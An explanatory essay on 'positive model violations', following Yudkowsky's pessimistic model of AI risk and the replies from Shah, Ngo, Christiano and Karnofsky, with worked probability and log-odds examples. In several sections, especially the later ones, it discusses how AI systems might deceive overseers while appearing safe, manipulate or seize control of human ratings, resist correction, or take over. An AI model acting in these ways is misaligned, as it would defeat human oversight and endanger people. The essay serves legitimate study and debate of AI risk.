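# Positive model violations: preparing to use unexpected good news about AI

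## What is a positive model violation, and where did the idea come from?

A positive model violation is a helpful development that shows some part of a pessimistic forecast to be wrong. The phrase comes from the debate over whether people can survive the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used it for the kind of event he thought survival had come to depend on. He did not know what the event would be, but he thought people could prepare for it, mostly by doing good work on plans he expected to fail.

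Two other terms are central to the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. The large AI companies are trying to build one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger, describes their stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to navigating social situations. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty is in aligning these more capable systems. A programmer can correct a weak system because she can see its mistakes, but if a more capable system designs a molecular machine that no human understands, nobody has a comparable way to check the design.

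Nate Soares, who ran the alignment research institute MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. He and Yudkowsky expected catastrophe because alignment seemed likely to take longer than competitors would need to catch up. Developers can train a system safely only on tasks where they can recognise a bad output. Yudkowsky expected the corrections from such training to stop working once the system became much more capable and could find manipulative plans that its overseers would miss, and a developer cannot retrain a system after a mistake that has killed everyone. Getting this right would take years of careful work, but he estimated that the first group to build AGI would have between three months and two years before another group built it too.

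That set of beliefs is the pessimistic model. It implies that AGI built by anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone. The mainline is the course of events that a person considers most likely, and for someone who holds the pessimistic model, it ends in extinction. Not everybody at MIRI held the model with the same confidence. When a staff member surveyed the research team in 2021, five people answered, and they put the chance of AI going very badly at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, though five answers may not represent the team.

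### The chat of September 2021

The idea first appeared as an answer to a question about staffing. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky opened an online chat room to take questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous even to him. MIRI published a partly redacted transcript on 11 November. It opens with Soares's odds on AGI by 2070, about 85 percent, and a note in which Yudkowsky conceded that pessimism about cooperation between AI companies can be self-fulfilling. He wrote that it was still better for the world to end a year later than at once, adding, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line comes from an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. Yudkowsky thought there was work to do in the meantime, whereas the condemned man could only wait.

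One guest asked how he would reassign the researchers within the group's influence if he were their dictator. He replied that he didn't know. The situation looked incredibly grim to him, and he said, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone". People could hope for a miracle that violated some aspect of his background model, and they could try to prepare for it without knowing what it was. Preparing, he said, probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", because people who manage that are better placed to use a miracle if one occurs.

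Nobody can prepare for an unknown event by studying it. But much of the progress people could make on the mainline, the expected version of the problem in which we lose, would also be useful if the problem turned out to be easier than it looks. Examples include understanding the systems better and having competent people who can keep a secret. So someone who cannot see the miracle can still work on the mainline and count the improved position as the gain. Yudkowsky called that gain "dignity" and later gave it a unit, the log odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. He assumed that work on the mainline carries over in this way, and asserted it more than he argued for it.

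Another guest asked whether the problem was mainly technical or social, and he said it was technical. He said a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards, and neither could a few major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In his example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds AGI first and somebody else follows within a year. If the second developer is Anthropic, a company recently founded by former OpenAI staff, it might hold back too. Two years on, the technology starts to reach Facebook's research group, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another.

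The guest answered that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. The guest had a point, because whether the problem is called technical or social depends on which side one assumes can't change. Yudkowsky assumed the social side couldn't. He had written fiction about a world that kept all its powerful computers in a single hidden base, and he was sure that Earth would never do the same. So in 2021 he was waiting for a miracle in alignment research, and he told the guests that no amount of diplomacy or secrecy would save anyone without technical progress.

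When a guest asked what dying with more dignity would look like in practice, he had few suggestions. National security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. AI companies might publish less, or agree not to race one another at the end. He wasn't sure that anyone could do these things in real life. On alignment research, he asked what other people were supposed to do when he himself wasn't sure what to try.

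Yudkowsky was more definite about what would spoil a miracle. One guest suggested stirring up public fear of AGI research to slow every project down. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for, and whether a frightened public would leave anyone able to run the project that could use a technical miracle if one arrived. A guest replied maybe, but hardly with a probability near 100 percent. Yudkowsky used the full phrase soon after. He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, but they needed a large closed project full of trustworthy people, and he knew of none. He said any world that got "some positive model violation" would plausibly need the same capability to take advantage of it, so he wanted to build it now.

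Yudkowsky also did not expect a miracle to work at once. A breakthrough that made alignment possible would still require some minimum amount of work, and the people doing it would have to finish before a less careful group reached AGI. A development's window is the time during which people can still use it. Readiness is capacity they build before the development arrives to shorten the time they need. By Yudkowsky's figures, the window would be at most two years if the breakthrough came only when AGI did. He therefore objected to leaving secrecy until the last months, when almost everything a rival needed would already be public.

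Yudkowsky was dismissive of waiting for its own sake. A guest proposed buying time by confining AI systems to narrow, well-specified tasks where human reviewers understand each action before they approve it. Yudkowsky replied that there were lots of things like that to do "while we wait for a miracle to pop out of nowhere", but that none of them involved a system powerful enough to save the world.

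The same conversation includes a case where a model was wrong in the other direction. Years earlier, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI would gain capability quickly by improving itself. By 2021 he had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how simple a general-purpose system could be and how fast it improved with more computing power. His error was mostly bad news, because rapid progress no longer had to wait for self-improvement. But it also meant that AI might spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any runaway growth began, which could give people time to study it. He could not tell whether that helped. It may take years to learn whether a given violation was positive.

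### A dispute about the word

"Miracle" was an unfortunate choice of word, because most readers take it to mean something nearly impossible, and waiting for that is a poor strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, recorded a correction in *Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer*, which breaks the conversation into separate claims. He explained that the word had implied surprise, not a negligible probability, and that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had suggested "surprising positive development" instead. Mowshowitz found this longer and less poetic but saw the need for it. As he reads Yudkowsky, every scenario in which people win involves a surprising positive development in the technical work, though its form is unknown, and every plan worth having should assume that one is possible.

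A commenter objected that the new phrase lost the distinction between a surprise and a model violation. Winning a million dollars with a lottery ticket is surprising, but it is consistent with how lotteries work. If you won without buying a ticket, you would have been wrong about how lotteries work. For AI, the commenter's example of a surprise was many researchers spontaneously deciding to switch to safety work. It would be a model violation if corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance, turned out to come naturally, because Yudkowsky had argued that it is unnatural for any system that plans coherently.

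The distinction matters in practice. Someone who thinks an event is unlikely can name it, put a rough probability on it and plan for it. Nobody can list their own mistaken beliefs in the same way, because they would already have changed any they knew to be wrong. People also have to rethink more after a violation. If a thousand researchers moved into safety tomorrow, more people would be working on alignment, but the arguments that it is difficult would not change. Natural corrigibility would remove one of the main arguments, and anyone who relied on it would have to re-examine the rest of their reasoning, including their estimate of how many years alignment takes.

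The commenter also argued that a violation need not be wildly improbable. People understand lightning and lotteries well, so they can safely ignore the magic wand. They understand the future of AI, geopolitics and human nature much less well, so they should expect some of their beliefs about these subjects to be wrong, for better and for worse.

*Re: Attempted Gears Analysis*, a point-by-point reply to Mowshowitz, shows another weakness of "surprise" as a test. Its author saw many ways AI could go, had little confidence in any of them, and so could not imagine an unsurprising future. A model violation requires a model specific enough to be wrong, but for someone this uncertain, every good outcome is a surprising positive development, so the phrase doesn't distinguish among them.

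MIRI came to blend the two terms, and by April 2022 a staff member was defining "miracle" as "surprising positive model violation". The terms are still worth keeping separate, because "surprising positive development" is broader. It covers any helpful event that people thought unlikely, whether or not it shows the model to be wrong. MIRI had already seen an example of the broader kind. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares gave only a 5 percent chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He was then so impressed by the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico, and by how well some key people seemed to grasp the problem, that his estimate of humanity's chances rose into double digits for a time. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people had understood less than he thought. The good news had raised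 his estimate without refuting anything he believed about alignment itself.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky kept using "dignity" through the following winter. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a compilation of passages from MIRI's published conversations, helps show what he meant, because in several of them he ranks failures from better to worse. In one, a developer is training a system to be corrigible. The developer can train it on simpler tasks and hold back more complicated ones, on which people could still detect a plot against the operators, to test whether the training worked. It is less dignified to train on the held-back tasks too, and less dignified still to run the test, see bad behaviour and carry on regardless. The worst failure is never to have thought of separating the training tasks from the test tasks.

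Yudkowsky expected everyone to die in all four cases, but only the developer who keeps the check separate from training gets a reliable test result. If corrigibility training worked better than Yudkowsky believed, that developer would have evidence of it. A developer who had trained on the check would see the same good behaviour but could conclude nothing from it. This supports his claim about preparation better than anything in the chat does, because here the dignified way to fail is also the one that would reveal a positive violation.

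On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reduces the post to three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; the right thing to do is maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt the mindset of dying with dignity.

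Yudkowsky developed the idea from the chat more fully partway through the post. He was arguing against people who adopt a comforting assumption and act as if it were true, and he contrasted them with the people in worlds that survive. Those people went on living in an awful reality and trying to improve their chances, until "the model broke in a positive direction, for once", and they had "the resources and the sanity to take advantage".

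In the chat, being in position had largely meant having teams, secrecy and technical skill. The post adds sanity and honesty. Suppose a group lies to the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and donations coming. If an unexpected hope then appears, the group must suddenly get everyone to act on the truth, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone would believe it by then. He made a similar point about public displays of panic, which lead onlookers to associate an accurate view of the danger with people who cannot control themselves.

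He did not promise that the break would come, and wrote that surprises that make life easier are no more common than surprises that make it harder. He compared the situation to rocketry. When engineers are fundamentally wrong about rockets, the prototype usually blows up earlier than they feared and in a way they hadn't foreseen, rather than flying where they wanted on half the fuel.

Because of the April 1 date, readers were unsure how much of this Yudkowsky meant. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a MIRI staff member explained that the title was a joke, since a high estimate of doom is not a strategy and MIRI had adopted no such policy. Yudkowsky was also joking in his answer to the final question, where he assures a worried reader that the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. The rest gave his actual views, though some of the wording was loose, such as a survival chance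 of "0%". The staff member added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and was not so committed to pessimism that it couldn't respond to better news.

Many readers disliked the framing even when they didn't dispute the odds. *Don't die with dignity* objected that it sounded demotivating and depressing, and proposed the card-game term "outs" instead. An out is a specific way of winning from a losing position, such as a card still in the deck that would turn a bad hand into a good one. The new term also changes the meaning, because a card player knows the deck and can count her outs, while someone waiting for a model violation doesn't know what the possibilities are.

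MIRI has since shifted its hopes toward policy. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* calling for a moratorium on further AI training runs. He wrote that if such a policy change happened, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had occurred. The next day he told Dwarkesh Patel, the host of The Lunar Society, that he had thought governments were very unlikely to do it. But his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to the idea, and he conceded that he might have been wrong to assume it had no popular support. Not even trying seemed to him "to lack dignity". A year later Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time. MIRI would continue to support some technical research, but its top priority was now broad public communication and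 policy change, the side of the problem that Yudkowsky had treated as fixed in 2021.

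## Why would a pessimist look for rescue outside the pessimistic model?

Someone can be 90 percent sure that the pessimistic model is right and still place nearly all her hope in its being wrong. The two attitudes fit together because her chance of survival is the sum of two parts:

P(survival) = P(model right) × P(survival if right) + P(model wrong) × P(survival if wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist is 90 percent confident in her model. She gives people a 0.1 percent chance of surviving if it is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. The first case adds 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09 percent, to her overall estimate of survival, and the second adds 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. Her total is 2.09 percent, and about 96 percent of that comes from the case where the model is wrong. If she tells people that survival is practically impossible, she is probably counting only the first case.

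Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result when the pessimist reasons back from survival. She starts with odds of 1 to 9 that her model is wrong, and survival is 200 times as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. If she survives, she should multiply her odds by 200, which makes them about 22 to 1 that the model was wrong.

Yudkowsky's own statements have this structure. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment, Richard Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, summarised him as predicting that alignment techniques would fall far short. Yudkowsky objected that he was not predicting this unconditionally. He wrote that on the present course humanity seemed "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurs". The distance is an estimate from inside the model, and the miracle is the second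 part of the sum.

The result depends heavily on the 20 percent. If the pessimist lowers it to 1 percent, her total falls to 0.19 percent, and only about 53 percent of that comes from cases where the model is wrong. If she lowers it below 0.9 percent, most of her total comes from cases where the model is right. She therefore has little reason to look outside the model unless its errors are fairly often in her favor.

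The model contains several arguments for catastrophe, and one of them may suffice, so an error somewhere in the model does not by itself make survival feasible. Yudkowsky told Ngo that eliminating five reasons for failure does little good if two remain that are much harder to eliminate. People also have to find a helpful error and use it in time. The 20 percent chance of survival if the model is wrong is therefore a product of two chances, for example a 40 percent chance that the error makes survival feasible and a 50 percent chance that people take advantage of it in time. If preparation raised the 50 percent to 60, it would add 0.4 percentage points to the total chance of survival, whereas doubling the chance of survival if the model is right would add only 0.09. But if only 2 percent of wrong models were wrong in a helpful enough way, the same preparation would add 0.02 points, less than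 the doubling would.

### The rocket comparison

Yudkowsky has argued that helpful errors are rare. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (November 2021), he and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, debated how confident a pessimist should be. Shah raised the possibility of a "Murphy bias", a habit of assuming the worst unless somebody has an ironclad argument for safety. He usually agreed that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky named, but he didn't see why people would almost certainly die if they left one unsolved. For instance, if developers trained a system on human judgments in safe situations, the good behaviour might or might not carry over to dangerous ones.

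Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to rockets. The strains and temperatures in a rocket are large compared with what the materials can stand, he said, so the design has to constrain every part of the system, and a mistake about any part can end in an explosion. An engineer who is wrong about a rocket does not discover that she underestimated the strength of steel and that the rocket has come back from orbit "with fewer scratches on the hull than expected". His April 2022 post has a later version of the same comparison, the rocket that fails to fly on half the fuel.

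Yudkowsky used two models to explain why unpleasant surprises outnumber pleasant ones. A first-order model is the engineer's own prediction of what the design will do. A second-order model corrects that prediction for the way such predictions usually go wrong. Unpleasant surprises are more common relative to the first-order model because people imagine events going to plan and then adjust too little for failure. Relative to a good second-order model, both kinds are equally likely. But he said such a model requires so much pessimism that things sometimes turn out better than expected, which onlookers find so strange that they laugh.

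Real rockets have a better record than he suggested. He said a new rocket blows up on its first four launches even when its builders work hard to prevent it. After SpaceX's Falcon 1 crashed into the Pacific, an article in The Space Review examined the first orbital launch attempts of different rocket families and concluded that most rockets do not blow up or crash on their first flights. Hill, a rocket scientist who responded to the article, still thought a successful first flight was worth bragging about, because engineers cannot test so many of the parts together until the rocket flies.

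Yudkowsky's point about the direction of errors still holds, since engineers may have found their harmful mistakes on the ground. The inference from "errors hurt" to "the first attempt fails" is weaker. A critic of a later version of the argument objected that it confuses having no second chance after a failure with having no chance to experiment beforehand. People may get only one attempt with the first dangerous AI system, but they can run many experiments on weaker ones.

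Yudkowsky conceded to Shah that early failures are informative, but thought they might not be informative enough. The researchers of the 1956 Dartmouth project hoped to produce strong AI over a summer. They learned from their failure that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build strong AI the following year.

### Being wrong about the difficulty

The rocket comparison fits an engineer's belief that her design will work. But much of the pessimistic model is a belief that nobody will find a working design in time, and this kind of belief can be too pessimistic. One commenter made this point under *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a post by an alignment researcher who rejects the pessimistic model and puts the chance of doom at around 5 percent. Someone assessing a hard project in advance lists the problems and then looks for solutions.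 She might notice that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spaceship but fail to think of better heat-resistant tiles. The commenter saw nothing unusual in being too pessimistic in this way.

Another commenter replied that the comparison was about builders, who rarely solve a problem without noticing. It would have been surprising if Edison had picked tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the switch to tungsten in fact took decades. But the commenter conceded that the comparison treats Yudkowsky as a builder. Problems are often harder than the builders think, and it isn't so unusual for a problem to be easier than an outside observer like Yudkowsky thinks.

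Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that being wrong about the difficulty was a major possible source of hope, and he gave an example. For decades most neural networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. Researchers eventually adopted a much simpler function, the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns all others into zero. It worked far better. Someone assessing deep networks in the sigmoid years could have described a real obstacle accurately and missed the easy idea that removed it. Yudkowsky added that this possibility did not make him wrong about any particular obstacle. He also did not expect the right idea to come from the same process that had produced the field's earlier naive optimism.

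MIRI's belief that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning could be an error of this kind. Its researchers had hoped to show that the conflict was superficial, but Soares told Shah, "We failed." Their failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that no solution exists, because people who had looked for something better than the sigmoid in its early decades might also have failed.

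Soares also suggested that optimists might answer the rocket comparison by arguing that many problems turn out to be easy, and people solve these quickly and stop noticing them, while society keeps its attention on the hard ones. If that is right, anyone who judges a new problem by the famous hard ones is working from a biased sample.

So the rocket comparison can't settle whether the 20 percent is right. It is a good reason to distrust a developer who is sure that a particular scheme will work, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model exaggerates the difficulty. A pessimist who uses it for the second purpose may be counting the same caution twice. Yudkowsky's stated aim was to be so pessimistic that each new observation was as likely to please him as to disappoint him. If he succeeded, his model already includes the lesson of the rockets, and applying it again to the chance that the model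 is wrong would make his estimate of that chance too low. He thought surprises in general were close to evenly balanced, telling Ngo that negative ones were "a tad more frequent" for people navigating with a bad map.

### Who can expect a pleasant surprise?

A careful reasoner cannot expect good news on balance. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it today. Under this principle, called conservation of expected evidence, her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

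Suppose the pessimist from the example will learn tomorrow whether her model is right. There is a 90 percent chance that her estimated chance of survival will fall from 2.09 percent to 0.1 percent, a loss of 1.99 points, and a 10 percent chance that it will rise to 20 percent, a gain of 17.91 points. The gain would be nine times as large as the loss but is one-ninth as likely, so each comes to about 1.79 points when weighted by its probability, and they cancel.

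The principle is therefore looser than Yudkowsky's requirement that pleasant and unpleasant surprises be equally likely. It fixes the average change in an estimate but not how often each kind of surprise occurs. Someone whose estimate is already near zero can expect frequent small disappointments and a rare large improvement without being inconsistent.

She can also expect survivors to have been pleasantly surprised. Good and bad news cancel out across all the futures she considers possible, but the model was wrong in about 96 percent of those in which people survive. This shows where survival would come from, but gives her no reason to put its probability above 2.09 percent.

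Yudkowsky used the same principle against optimists. He argued that they know early AI researchers expected quick success and then spent decades on the problem, yet they wait for their own disappointments before lowering their hopes. In his view, if they can predict the correction, they should make it now. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they tried ideas and saw them fail. The bet did not go ahead because Shah realised that Yudkowsky meant a failure that killed everybody.

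Conservation of expected evidence applies to pessimists too. A pessimist who raises her estimate of survival year after year in response to good news was probably too pessimistic at the start.

### Log odds and expected value

Ranking work by Yudkowsky's unit of dignity, the log odds of survival, can give different priorities from the sum above. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity. Yudkowsky joked that doubling humanity's chance "from 0% to 0%" would count, meaning a chance that rounds to zero both before and after.

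The scale is useful when the chance of survival is small, because it makes early progress easy to see. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is barely visible on an ordinary graph, but ten such doublings of the odds would raise the chance from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent.

To see what a gain in log odds is worth in probability, write L as ln p − ln(1 − p) and differentiate:

dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so dp/dL = p(1 − p)

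A small increase in log odds raises a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the increase. The multiplier is 0.16 at p = 0.2 and just under 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the same increase in log odds raises the probability about 160 times as much in the first case. Plotted against log odds, probability is an S-shaped curve that is almost flat where the probability is near zero and steepest where it is 50 percent.

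Suppose the pessimist can choose between two projects. Each shifts the log odds by 0.1, but Project A works only if the model is right and Project B only if it is wrong.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it helps | 90% | 10% |
| Gain in survival when it helps | 0.01 points | 1.6 points |
| Expected gain in survival | 0.009 points | 0.16 points |
| Expected gain in log odds | 0.09 | 0.01 |

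Project B is about 18 times better than Project A when judged by expected survival, although it will probably prove useless. Judging by expected log odds instead makes Project A nine times better. If the chance of survival with a wrong model is only 1 percent, the two projects raise the chance of survival by almost the same amount, and the case for Project B largely disappears.

A commenter on the April 2022 post objected that the log-odds score gives little reason to pursue actions that succeed if one's model is wrong and people are really nearer the middle of the curve. Such actions make sense on an expected-value view because people's chances are easier to raise there, but the same effort adds equally to the log-odds score anywhere on the curve. The commenter suspected that the score was a way to justify working on alignment when the chances seem close to zero, and did not find it compelling.

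Another commenter showed that averaging log odds gives inconsistent rankings. A coin toss between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival gives 0.55 percent overall, which is better than a flat 0.5 percent. But the average of the toss's two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32 percent, so anyone who averages log odds would call the toss worse. That person would sometimes refuse to find out how the coin had landed, because knowing would lower her average log odds even though it couldn't hurt her chances.

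One reply defended log odds as a short-term rule, comparing it to a gambler's rule of staking only a fraction of her money at a time. She refuses a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling everything and a 49 percent chance of ruin because she expects more chances to bet. The reply argued that people with a low chance of survival should likewise collect improvements that add up, provided, among other conditions, that they expect more such opportunities and don't expect any that offer a large gain in probability all at once. A further comment objected that, by conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expected a run of such gains should already have raised her estimate.

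The condition about lump sums is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's position, because a positive model violation is a lump sum. In the example, it raises the chance of survival from about 2 percent to 20 percent. Someone who hopes for one can still use log odds to measure progress within a single scenario, but she should use probability when dividing her effort between scenarios. Separately, the gambler's fear of ruin is a sound reason to reject a desperate plan that would destroy people's other chances, but neither Project A nor Project B does that.

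Some work would help whether or not the model is right. Another commenter gave the example of electing a president who understood the danger. This would not solve alignment, but it would make "letters from Einstein" more likely to work, a reference to Einstein's warning to Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. If such a project gave the full push of 0.1 in both cases, it would add about 0.17 points of survival, slightly more than Project B, and about 95 percent of that gain would come from the cases where the model was wrong. If only half the push carried over to those cases, the gain would be about 0.09 points, clearly less than Project B's. At these figures, Yudkowsky's advice to work on the mainline beats aiming directly at the model's errors only if nearly all of the work carries over, or if nobody knows where those errors are.

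## Does a good outcome need a surprise at all?

The pessimist in the example thought her model had a 90 percent chance of being right. Some people who have studied the same arguments think the chance is much lower and that people could survive AGI without anything surprising happening, though they don't think AGI is safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. But he disputed the claims implying that ordinary research, in which people try things and learn from what fails, is hopeless.

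His first objection also applies to the rocket comparison. People may get only one try with the first dangerous system, but they can still experiment on weaker ones. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test remedies on them. He worried that nothing forces a company to finish this work before it builds AGI.

Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the order of events. In Yudkowsky's stories, a single system designs nanotechnology and defeats everyone at once. Christiano expected weaker systems to arrive first, and thought that by the time any system could do this, they would already have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly accelerated human research.

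Third, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what an aligned system would have to do. Yudkowsky thought somebody would need to use one for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano thought aligned systems could reduce the risk through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly. If no single act has to be decisive, a good outcome doesn't require a breakthrough that makes such an act possible.

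The first disagreement had already come up between Shah and Yudkowsky. Shah suspected that it explained most of the pessimists' confidence. He mostly rejected the view that weak systems teach us little, but he could think of three reasons for it. Weak systems may respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence. They may be misaligned but behave well until they are strong enough to win. Or progress may be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems. The second reason is the hardest to test, because a misaligned system that behaves well for now gives the same results as a safe one.

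### "Success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the phrase "success without dignity" to describe how people might survive without doing anything impressive. He gave people more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and produces no very surprising insights.

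His story begins with AI systems of roughly human ability. Developers train a model on a vast amount of human writing and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that people approve of. The model may already have learned from the writing what it means to do what a supervisor is hoping for. If so, a fairly small amount of reward might be enough to make it act on that idea. It will also have learned what it means to fool a supervisor, but a system no cleverer than a person may struggle to fool people who audit its work.

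Karnofsky thought that danger was likely by default, but not certain. Much depends on how often people reward a deceptive answer by mistake, whether they approve each step of the work or only the final result, and whether capable systems naturally form ambitious goals. The leading models of the time had received little reinforcement learning. He saw this as a good sign, but guessed that the situation would get worse.

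Developers could improve the odds with known methods. They could train "AI watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, and check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it not to. They might even train a system on its internal states, though this could just teach it to disguise them. Karnofsky saw many ways for these measures to fail, but thought nobody should be shocked if some worked very well.

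The next stage is to use these systems before somebody builds more dangerous ones. They could do alignment research, look for evidence of danger and help monitor other developers. They could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, but safety research would not have to keep pace for long. It might be enough to find one alignment method that needs few resources and still works on more capable systems, or one demonstration of danger strong enough to persuade governments to impose standards. AI might also become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even a very capable hostile system.

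In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky estimates that people could get millions of years' worth of human labour out of AI systems at this stage, even if the stage lasted only months. Eight million copies working at human speed for three months would do two million years' worth. Aligned systems would then outnumber misaligned ones and could help people suppress the misaligned ones. Karnofsky thinks the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins.

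He considered three main objections. AI might pass human ability so quickly that no one would have used human-level systems first, human-level ability might come with misaligned ambitions, or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few hostile systems could win anyway. He rated each as less than 50 percent likely, but the risks accumulate. If each had a 40 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. That fits his figure of more than 10 percent, but it is still low.

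Karnofsky also thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and nothing in his assumptions made it certain. One reader replied that people have seldom controlled how their technologies affect society, so a good outcome would require a radical change for the better. Both arguments depend on which outcome one treats as the default, so neither is very convincing without an estimate of how hard alignment is.

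### One person's miracle

Christiano and Karnofsky both give a large role to AI systems that help with alignment research. Yudkowsky had discussed the same possibility with Ngo and called it "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". He thought it more likely than other miracles people could name beforehand, but still very unlikely. He also thought a system able to do alignment research well enough to matter would already be dangerous. Shah found AI help with alignment research plausible and wished the debate had spent more time on it.

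Whether an event is a model violation depends on whose model it is. Shah said many of his questions to Yudkowsky would describe ways to survive that involved luck and reflected badly on our civilization, but seemed less improbable than the word "miracle" implied.

They also disagreed about what would count as help. When Yudkowsky asked for something concrete, Shah suggested AI assistants that give understandable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs on which a system would do something people consider bad. Yudkowsky answered that "AI helping with alignment" could mean three things. It could mean a brilliant system that hands over a textbook from the future, but such a system would be powerful enough to kill everyone. It could mean help with literature reviews, which is safe but too weak. Or it could mean tricks for making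 neural networks easier to read, which he said had always been the plan, but he did not expect them to be enough.

Shah meant the third. Yudkowsky said he could produce endless ideas like these, and that if people could test 60 of them, the usual success rate of 5 percent would give three that worked. But he thought better tools for reading a network would only give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, not a way to change the plan. Shah pointed out that developers could train the system on the bad inputs their assistants found. If such tools arrived and worked, Shah would see a real reduction in risk, while Yudkowsky would see roughly what he had already expected to happen before AI killed everyone.

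An event can test the two views only if both sides agree in advance on what it is. Suppose they choose a safe AI system finding an alignment method that both would trust. A pessimist might give this a 5 percent chance and an optimist 60 percent. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the pessimist's model would be only about 43 percent sure if it happened, and about 96 percent sure if it didn't. The discovery should therefore change the pessimist's mind, even though it would hardly surprise the optimist.

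*Re: Attempted Gears Analysis*, the reply to Mowshowitz, uses a very different model, in which positive surprises are "not a prerequisite to human survival". Its author was already optimistic about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers are training it towards. The author expected AGI designs to vary widely and thought some would do nothing interesting unless developers aligned them correctly, so a mistake with one of these would produce a useless machine instead of a hostile one. The author saw the main danger as a person deliberately telling an AI to take over the world. For someone with this view, good news about inner alignment would change little, and the valuable surprise would be a way to stop malicious users.

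The author hoped to keep AI systems safe by forcing them to use models simple enough for people to understand. A commenter compared this to a dial, with some settings where the system is simple enough to understand and others where it is powerful enough to invent new technology. The method works only if those ranges overlap, and the commenter suspected that they don't. The author also predicted that systems like GPT would run out of data and computing power before reaching AGI, which meant that much of this optimism was about designs nobody had built.

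### The pessimists' reply

Shah kept asking why a capable system would have a bad goal, since showing that it could kill everyone did not answer this. Yudkowsky eventually gave two main reasons. The first was a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet it produced minds that could build Moon rockets but didn't care much about spreading genes. In new situations, people's abilities held up much better than the match between their goals and what selection had favoured. He expected the same of a trained AI system.

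The second reason applies even if training works perfectly. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what produces high ratings will learn to exploit those mistakes. It could get the highest ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the ratings. Shah thought AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems and catch this. The evolutionary comparison is only one case, and natural selection, unlike a developer, could not inspect a mind partway through the process and try to correct it. But the second reason doesn't depend on the comparison, and Karnofsky's first stage needs an answer to it.

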